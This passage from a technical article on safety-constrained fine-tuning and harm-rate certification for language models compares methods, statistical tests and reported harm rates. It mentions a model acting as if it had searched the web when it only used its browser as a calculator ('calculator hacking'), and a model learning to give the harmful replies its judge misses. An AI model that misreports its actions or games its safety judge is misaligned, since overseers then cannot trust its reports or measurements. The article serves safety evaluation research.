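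This guarantee is much better than one for a checkpoint mixture because it covers every checkpoint, including the last. It also doesn't require convexity, a very wide network or a perfect optimiser. However, it doesn't guarantee good task performance. The flow stops only at stationary points of the constrained problem, where the task loss may be far from the best feasible value.

The proof requires smooth functions and, at the limit, some direction that lowers g. The ramp isn't quite smooth because it has a corner, which at the settings above is at Δ = 0, where every pair starts. Rounding off the corner would fix this.

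The differences between the proof and the training runs are more serious. Real training takes finite steps, and the runs use a κ of one over the learning rate, which lets a single step use all the slack predicted by a linear approximation. If g curves upwards, the step can overshoot the limit. For example, with one weight and g = θ² − 1, a model at θ = 0.5 has a slack of 0.75 and a slope of 1, so it can move to θ = 1.25, where g is 0.56, above the limit of 0.

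The runs also estimate g from batches of 10 safety pairs. A single regression adds at least 0.1 to a batch's average ramp, which puts the batch over the 5% limit, while a batch with no regressions provides little evidence about the other 4,990 pairs. The learning rate is 0.00001, so κ is 100,000. When a batch is over the limit by 0.05, the rule requires ∇g · d ≤ −5,000, and when a batch is under it by 0.05, the rule allows anything up to 5,000. Unless the gradients are very large, the method probably behaves much like a switch between task training and safety training.

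Finally, the runs use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step and can undo the correction. For example, if ∇g = (1, 1), a step along (1, −1) leaves g unchanged, but doubling its first component gives (2, −1), which increases g. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest an optional buffer against sampling noise but list no value for it among their settings.

Chen and colleagues instead project the weights onto a ball that contains both harmful and harmless models, so the multiplier has to limit harm. Projecting the weights onto the set of feasible models would be more direct, but that set is generally non-convex, and Allibhoy and Cortés warn that such methods may then fail. The allowed directions at a given point form a convex set whatever the shape of the feasible region, which is why the correction has a simple formula.

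### Fine-tuning on data that is half harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Qwen 3.5 4B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe replies from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and replies with human safety labels, to produce the aligned reference model θ₀. They then fine-tuned θ₀ with adapters for 20 passes through 1,000 examples. Half of the examples were harmful replies to harmful prompts, and the other half came from one of three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AG News) or school mathematics (GSM8K).

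The harm score is the share of 700 held-out harmful prompts for which an automatic judge put the probability of harm above 0.4. Task accuracy is measured on 200 test questions. The baselines are plain fine-tuning and seven published defences. Vaccine and Booster change the alignment stage; Lisa, SafeGrad, AsFT and SaLoRA change the fine-tuning; and SafeLoRA corrects the finished adapter. Each cell below gives the harm score and then the task accuracy, in per cent. The figures are averages over three runs, except those for the aligned models.

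| Model and task | Aligned model | Plain fine-tuning | Projected directions | Least harmful of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, sentiment | 35.0 / 94.0 | 54.6 / 97.3 | 34.0 / 95.7 | 36.3 / 95.2 (SafeLoRA) |
| Qwen 4B, news | 35.0 / 89.0 | 54.5 / 89.0 | 34.0 / 92.7 | 35.8 / 89.8 (SafeLoRA) |
| Qwen 4B, maths | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 36.0 / 26.7 | 34.8 / 13.8 (AsFT) |
| Qwen 9B, sentiment | 54.6 / 98.0 | 67.0 / 98.0 | 53.9 / 95.7 | 52.9 / 97.2 (AsFT) |
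| Qwen 9B, news | 54.6 / 85.5 | 67.2 / 90.3 | 53.6 / 90.2 | 50.9 / 88.5 (SafeLoRA) |
| Qwen 9B, maths | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 54.8 / 32.5 | 50.1 / 25.8 (SafeLoRA) |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 78.6 / 83.0 | 91.0 / 99.5 | 77.6 / 98.5 | 79.4 / 87.8 (SafeLoRA) |
| Llama 8B, news | 78.6 / 85.0 | 91.5 / 98.0 | 78.5 / 92.8 | 79.0 / 91.0 (SafeLoRA) |
| Llama 8B, maths | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 | 77.8 / 17.3 (SafeLoRA) |

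Plain fine-tuning raised the harm score by 11 to 29 points. With projected directions, the average score stayed within one point of the aligned model's in all nine cases, even though half the training data was harmful. The method had the lowest harm score in four cases, and in the three mathematics cases it was more accurate than the defences with lower harm scores. On Qwen 4B, Vaccine and Booster did worse than no defence on every task.

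For Qwen 9B, the harm score barely changed, but the judge's 90th-percentile harm probability rose from 0.78 in the aligned model to between 0.82 and 0.86.

With less harmful data the choice between methods is harder. When only 5% of the mathematics data was harmful, Qwen 4B reached a harm score of 38.6% and an accuracy of 39.5%. SafeGrad reached 41.5% and 62.3%, and a developer might well accept three more points of harm for 23 points of accuracy. (In this case projected directions also left harm 3.6 points above the aligned model.)

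The correction needs a second gradient, which doubles the time per step. Entesari and Fazlyab also enforced the same constraint with an ordinary moving multiplier on Qwen 4B. Harm was 2.2 points higher than with projection on news and 7.7 points higher on mathematics, but 0.6 points lower on sentiment, with similar accuracy throughout. Mathematics scores varied a lot between runs, so the advantage of projection over a multiplier is uncertain.

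### Why a 5% limit goes with a 79% harm score

The runs set α to 5%, which limits the share of stored safe replies that may become noticeably less likely than they were in the aligned model. Harm scores of 34% to 79% don't show that training broke this limit, because if the aligned model already answers most harmful prompts harmfully, a fine-tuned model can do the same without making any stored safe reply noticeably less likely. The alignment stage had raised the harm scores of two models, from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen 9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama.

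The harm score also depends on what the model writes, but the constraint is computed only on stored replies. Suppose the aligned model gives the stored reply to some prompt 1% of the time, other safe replies 98% of the time and harmful replies 1% of the time. Fine-tuning could turn half of those other safe replies into harmful ones without changing the probability of the stored reply. Δ would then be zero, even though the harm rate for that prompt had risen from 1% to 50%. The fixed-refusal surrogate discussed earlier avoids this because it requires the stored refusal to have a high probability, whereas this constraint only requires the stored reply not to lose probability.

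An experiment with Antibody, a defence that changes both alignment and fine-tuning, suggests that this gap matters in practice. Antibody's alignment stage produced much safer starting models, with harm scores of 20.4%, 22.4% and 42.6%. Fine-tuning those models using projected directions with the same α and τ raised the scores by 12 to 22 points. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the likelihood of stored replies doesn't capture all of the extra safety, and that τ needed retuning. Antibody alone ended with less harm than projected directions applied to the standard aligned model in eight of the nine cases.

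The value of α also had little effect on harm. Raising it from 1% to 20% on Qwen 4B left the harm score between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no clear trend. Entesari and Fazlyab see this as robustness, but it also means a developer can't use α to set the harm rate. For future work, they propose applying the constraint to scores of the model's own replies, which would bring it much closer to a limit on H.

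### A separate limit for every example

Hounie and colleagues go further and allow no violations. Their method, from July 2026, gives every training example its own limit and multiplier λᵢ, so a hard example can get a large weight without increasing the weight on easy ones. In their safety experiment, the probability of a refusal has a lower limit on every harmful prompt and an upper limit on every harmless one. Within those limits, the trained model stays as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe model.

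Pandit and colleagues object that enforcing safety on every sample means controlling the worst case over all possible replies, which they expect to be brittle. Hounie and colleagues avoid searching over all replies by constraining only the probability of preset refusals to the training prompts.

Their other change is to use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds curvature to the penalty. Let vᵢ be the amount by which example i exceeds its limit, and c a positive weight. The method minimises:

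f(θ) + average over i of [c·max(0, vᵢ + λᵢ/(2c))² − λᵢ²/(4c)]

The earlier cosine example shows why the squared term helps. No multiplier in the ordinary Lagrangian puts the minimum at the best feasible choice, x = π/6, but the augmented version with c = 3 and λ = 0.577 has its minimum exactly there. Its value is 0.87 at π/6, 0.97 at x = 0 and 1.04 at x = π/2.

This is an instance of a general result. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, that strong duality can hold for the augmented Lagrangian in non-convex problems where it fails for the ordinary one. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) prove in *AL-CoLe* that this duality holds for constrained learning under conditions that include a non-convex counterpart of the margin. They also warn that the best multipliers may exist only as a limit that training approaches but never reaches.

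Strong duality still doesn't make the minimum easy to find. In the cosine example, gradient steps that start above about 73 degrees end at the infeasible point, x = π/2. The convergence theorem requires the error in each round of minimisation to shrink towards zero, but the experiments take only one gradient step per multiplier update.

Some limits are impossible to meet, for instance because someone has labelled a harmless prompt as harmful. The multiplier for such an example would keep growing forever. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training relax each limit by an amount uᵢ, with a penalty of b·uᵢ². If an example misses its limit by at least 0.1 and b = 20, its multiplier settles at 2 × 20 × 0.1 = 4.

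The optimal relaxation is always just large enough to cover the violation, so the relaxed problem amounts to minimising f plus b times the average squared violation. This has the same drawback as other fixed penalties, because the developer sets b rather than the harm rate.

They tested the method on a Llama-7B model, using about 12,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The win rate in the table, corrected for length, is the share of ordinary instructions on which GPT-5.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

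| Training method | Refused harmful prompts | Replies the cost model scored harmless | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average limit, loose | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average limit, medium | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average limit, strict | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Limit on every example | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed, b = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
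| Relaxed, b = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

A strict enough average limit produced as many refusals as separate limits did, so limiting the average can be enough here. Separate limits preserved more helpfulness, with a win rate 3.8 points higher. The relaxed versions regained helpfulness but were much less safe.

The clearest benefit of separate limits is that they reduce the worst violations. Hounie and colleagues averaged the constraint loss over the worst 5% of test examples. For safety, the result was 0.09 with separate limits, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. For a model trained to rank search results, the figures were 2.4, 120 and 105, respectively. Tightening the average limit didn't help on the ranking task, where the figure stayed above 110 at all five settings. The extra multipliers added no noticeable training time.

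These improvements don't always carry over to new prompts. In an earlier attempt with another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, separate limits changed the distribution of losses on the training examples but left it almost the same on test examples. Hounie and colleagues then built their safety set from BeaverTails, keeping only examples that more than two human labellers had labelled unanimously. They give no bound on how many new prompts will break a limit that every training prompt meets.

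## Does a limit met in training hold in deployment?

The methods described so far control harm on the training prompts, but a model can behave differently on others. Testing the finished model on fresh prompts gives a bound on its harm rate that doesn't depend on how the developer trained it.

### Counting harmful replies

Suppose a developer draws n prompts independently from P, samples one reply to each under the deployed settings, and finds no harmful replies. If the true harm rate is H, the probability of this result is (1 − H)ⁿ. For any model above the limit α, it is less than (1 − α)ⁿ, so the developer chooses n to make that at most 5%:

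(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which holds if n ≥ ln(20)/α ≈ 3/α

Equivalently, if none of n tested replies is harmful, the harm rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The last column of the table gives the number of replies in a longer test that allows a few harmful ones.

| Harm limit | Replies needed if none may be harmful | Replies needed if up to 10 may be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 1,700 |
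| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 17,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 1.7 million |

A model with a harm rate of half the limit passes the short test only about 22% of the time, but passes the longer test about 76% of the time. Unlike the sample sizes in constrained-learning theory, the test lengths don't grow with the number of weights, because the bound has to hold for only one finished model.

The 95% means that a model above the limit fails the test at least 95% of the time. The share of passing models that are safe can be much lower. If a training method produced 99 models just over the limit for every safe one, about five of the 99 would pass, and at most one of the models that passed would be safe.

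### Why the test prompts must be fresh

The calculation assumes that the developer chose the model without looking at the test results. Suppose the developer tests 100 checkpoints on 299 replies each and keeps one that gave no harmful replies. If every checkpoint's harm rate is just over a 1% limit, each has about a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is above 99%.

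One remedy is to divide the 5% among the checkpoints, so that each has at most a 0.05% chance of passing wrongly. This raises the number of replies needed from 299 to 757 per checkpoint. Choosing a checkpoint on other data and testing only that one takes far fewer test replies. The same problem arises when a developer tunes a threshold. *IntroConformal* (2026), which removes doubtful claims from replies about images, notes that a bound for each threshold does not cover all of them together. Separate tests at a 10% risk and a 10% failure probability guarantee only a 17% risk limit for the whole set of thresholds.

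Testing on fresh prompts doesn't prevent a false pass if a developer keeps retraining and retesting until a model passes. If each new model is just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is more than half after 14 attempts.

### Training that can end without a model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a test of this kind into Safe RLHF. The developer chooses a limit τ on the mean cost-model score and an acceptable failure probability δ. The method then has three steps:

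1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a candidate model on the first set, using a moving multiplier to keep an inflated estimate of its mean cost below τ.
3. Sample replies to the test prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the mean cost. If the bound is at most τ, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

If the m test replies have mean cost C̄ and standard deviation s, the bound in the third step is:

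U = C̄ + t·s/√m

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 10% and a large m. The method can return an unsafe model only if U falls below the true mean cost, which happens with probability at most δ. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, but a developer who then goes back to the original model has no assurance that it is safe.

The second step replaces t/√m with a larger factor, 4t/√(batch size) + 2t/√m, because repeated evaluation on the training data makes a candidate look safer than it is. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, a batch has 128 replies and the test set has 4,000, the training target for the mean cost is about 5 points below the limit, while the test requires a margin of only 0.2 points.

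In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1,000 resampled prompts and an allowed failure rate of δ = 10%, every candidate passed the test and none proved unsafe. By the zero-failure formula, 30 successes are just enough to put the failure rate below 10% if the trials are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because each used resampled data. The experiment also never produced a "No Solution Found" result, so it provides little evidence of how well the test detects unsafe candidates.

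Chittepu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 3B once at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). Their method met all five, and ordinary Safe RLHF met the first three. GPT-4o-mini judged replies from their method more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29. The buffer in training could explain these gains, and a developer could get a similar buffer by giving Safe RLHF a stricter limit, though the guarantee comes only from the final test.

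That guarantee concerns the cost model's mean score, not true harm, and even the score's zero point is arbitrary. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on which of two replies people found more harmful, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well but would change which models meet a limit of zero. (Safe RLHF has extra loss terms that push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below.)

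A developer could run the same procedure with true harm labels of 0 or 1, but would have to replace the t-test. If no reply in the sample is harmful, both C̄ and s are zero, so U is zero and the test certifies any limit. A model with a 1% harm rate produces no harmful replies in about 37% of samples of 100. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded score. It is valid here, but it needs about 15,000 harmless replies to certify a 1% limit at 95% confidence, compared with 299 for an exact binomial test.

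### Adjusting a filter instead of the weights

Conformal risk control puts a filter after the model and uses test data to set how strict it is. Each reply gets a risk score, and the filter blocks replies that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of harmful replies that get through. If k harmful replies get through among n calibration examples, the method picks the least strict threshold for which:

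(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 999 and a 1% limit, k can be as high as 9. The next reply that gets through is then harmful with probability at most 1%, if the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies this to safety measures while treating the language models as black boxes.

The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular filter may let through more than that. If a fixed system gave 9 harmful replies in 999, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate would be about 1.6%. IntroConformal uses a stricter version that keeps the risk below the limit with a chosen confidence.

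The limit also applies only to prompts overall. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for each kind of input are generally impossible with finite data, so a system that meets a 1% limit overall may exceed it on medical questions. Most conformal methods filter outputs, but *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) shifts the model's output distribution towards more reliable replies, aiming to limit false claims rather than harm.

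### When the judge makes mistakes

The discussion so far assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose an automatic judge flags 90% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate), and that the true harm rate is 0.1%. Among 100,000 replies, 100 are harmful. The judge flags 90 of these and 999 of the 99,900 harmless replies, giving a measured rate of about 1.09%. A developer with a 1% limit might then reject a model whose true harm rate is a tenth of that limit.

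With sensitivity q and false-alarm rate a, the measured rate is qH + a(1 − H). Solving for H gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

H = (measured rate − a)/(q − a)

In the example, (1.089% − 1%)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in q and a.

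That uncertainty matters a lot when harm is rare. If the developer estimates the false-alarm rate at 0.9% when it is actually 1%, the corrected harm rate is 0.21%, twice the true rate. If the estimate is 1.1%, the corrected rate is negative. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 harmless replies labelled by people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers, estimated its judge's false-alarm rate from 94 examples, three of which were false alarms. The paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below 3.2%, which would make the correction useless for a harm limit of 1%.

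It's easier to have people read every flagged reply. In the example they would read 1,089 replies and clear 999, leaving a rate of 0.09%. The count would still leave out the ten harmful replies that the judge missed.

Misses can be a much bigger problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. For a judge with sensitivity q, the zero-failure bound over n replies becomes 3/(qn). If none of 3,000 replies is flagged, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.11% at 90% sensitivity, but 0.5% at 20%.

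The sensitivity also has to be right for the model being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a judge's error rates across models assumes the judge makes the same errors on each. Training against a judge could easily break this assumption, because the model may learn to give the harmful replies the judge misses. A developer should therefore use a different judge, or people, for the final test.

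### When the prompts change

A test bounds the harm rate for P, the distribution that supplied its prompts. Let Q be the distribution of prompts in deployment, and let h̄(x) be the chance that the model gives a harmful reply to prompt x. The harm rate changes by:

H_Q − H_P = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))·h̄(x), summing over prompts x

Since h̄(x) is between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when h̄ is 1 on every prompt that has become more common and 0 on the rest. The harm rate can therefore rise by as much as the total variation distance between P and Q, the share of probability that has moved. If 1% of traffic moves to new prompts, the harm rate can rise by up to one percentage point.

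How much the harm rate rises depends on the new prompts. If they make up 1% of traffic and the model answers 30% of them harmfully, they add about 0.3 percentage points, so a model that passed its test with a harm rate of 0.1% would then have a rate of about 0.4%. A developer usually can't measure the total variation distance between two distributions of text, because samples of prompts rarely overlap. But a developer who knows the harm rate for each type of request can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of requests changes.

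Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a new model write the next reply in users' past conversations with an earlier model. They graded these replies to forecast harm rates, then compared the forecasts with the rates in ChatGPT traffic after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for harassment was 36.5 per 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 63.4. A developer with a harassment limit of 0.05% (50 per 100,000) would have approved the model based on the forecast and then exceeded the limit in deployment.

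The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2. Changes in users' prompts explain little of this error. Williams and colleagues separated the effect of those changes from the effect of differences between the simulation and the live system, and found that the latter caused the biggest misses. Without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

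Rates also drifted after release. For the typical category, they varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) may have caused some of the variation within a deployment. A developer therefore needs to repeat the test on recent traffic.

People who deliberately seek harmful replies choose prompts that are rare in P, so the total variation bound can be close to 100%. They can also retry a prompt. If it has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one about 63% of the time. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as successful against an attacker with n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

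The test result also applies only to the weights the developer tested. Fine-tuning even on harmless data can raise the harm rate sharply, so anyone who fine-tunes a certified model needs to test it again.

### Harm too rare to count

Certifying by counting that at most one reply in ten million is harmful would take about 30 million replies, all of them harmless. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare harm from smaller samples.

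One approach is to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's chance of producing a given behaviour. They found that the highest chance in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set, which let them forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

Another approach is importance sampling, which makes harm more common in the sample and then corrects for the increase. Suppose a model answers one prompt harmfully once in 100,000 tries, and a copy altered to be more harmful does so 10% of the time. In 1,000 replies from the copy, about 100 are harmful. The developer weights each harmful reply by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the copy's, which averages 0.0001 here. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or one in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language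 Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines altered models with rare-event statistics to estimate the chance of harm for a given prompt. However, if the copy almost never gives some kind of harmful reply that the original gives, the estimate can be far too low, and nothing in the data would show the error.

These estimates also depend on the choice of P. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the prompt distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that finding one failure does not establish its probability. For now, these methods are better suited to finding problems than to certifying that a model meets a limit.

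### What limits do current models meet?

Whether a limit met in training holds in deployment depends heavily on the prompts. The table compares two failure rates that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4, one on prompts chosen because they had previously caused trouble and the other in ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

| Category | Challenging prompts | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
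| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 0.016% |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.004% |

The harassment rate is about 330 times higher on the challenging prompts than in ordinary traffic. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the model made no errors on the challenging prompts and still failed in ordinary traffic, so passing a hard test doesn't guarantee a failure rate of zero.

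Williams and colleagues tracked 11 categories of disallowed content, whose rates add up to 0.31%. The share of replies in at least one category is therefore between 0.11%, the rate for sexual content, the most common category, and 0.31%. By these measurements, GPT-5.4 would meet a combined limit of 1% but not one of 0.1%. If each category had its own limit, the model would meet a limit of 0.1% in ten of the 11 categories and a limit of 0.001% in none.

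These figures come from an automatic grader and exclude business customers, among others. At the lowest rates, the measured rate depends as much on the grader as on the model. One false alarm per 27,000 replies would produce the entire measured self-harm rate.

OpenAI has since published forecasts of this kind in its system card for GPT-5.5. It expects the real rates to be lower than forecast, because the forecasts don't account for safeguards outside the model.

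Anthropic tests its models on requests that are harmful or pose a risk, so its figures are closer to a worst case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, gives results for the bare model and for the same weights with the system prompt used on claude.ai, its consumer website. Here they are as failure rates:

| Test | Bare model | With the claude.ai system prompt |
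|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Child safety, single requests | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Child safety, whole conversations | 16% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single requests | 0.70% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversations | 40% | 6% |

The system prompt cut the overall failure rate by a factor of 11 without any change to the weights, so a developer who certifies a model with one system prompt can't assume that the result holds with another. Testing only single requests can also miss failures that build up over a conversation. (The conversation tests are small, with error margins of up to 14 points, and have their own grading rules.)

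Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict. For example, many of the replies it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included practical detail. By that standard, a 1% limit on failures is realistic for single harmful requests with the claude.ai system prompt, but not for the model without a system prompt or for long conversations about self-harm.
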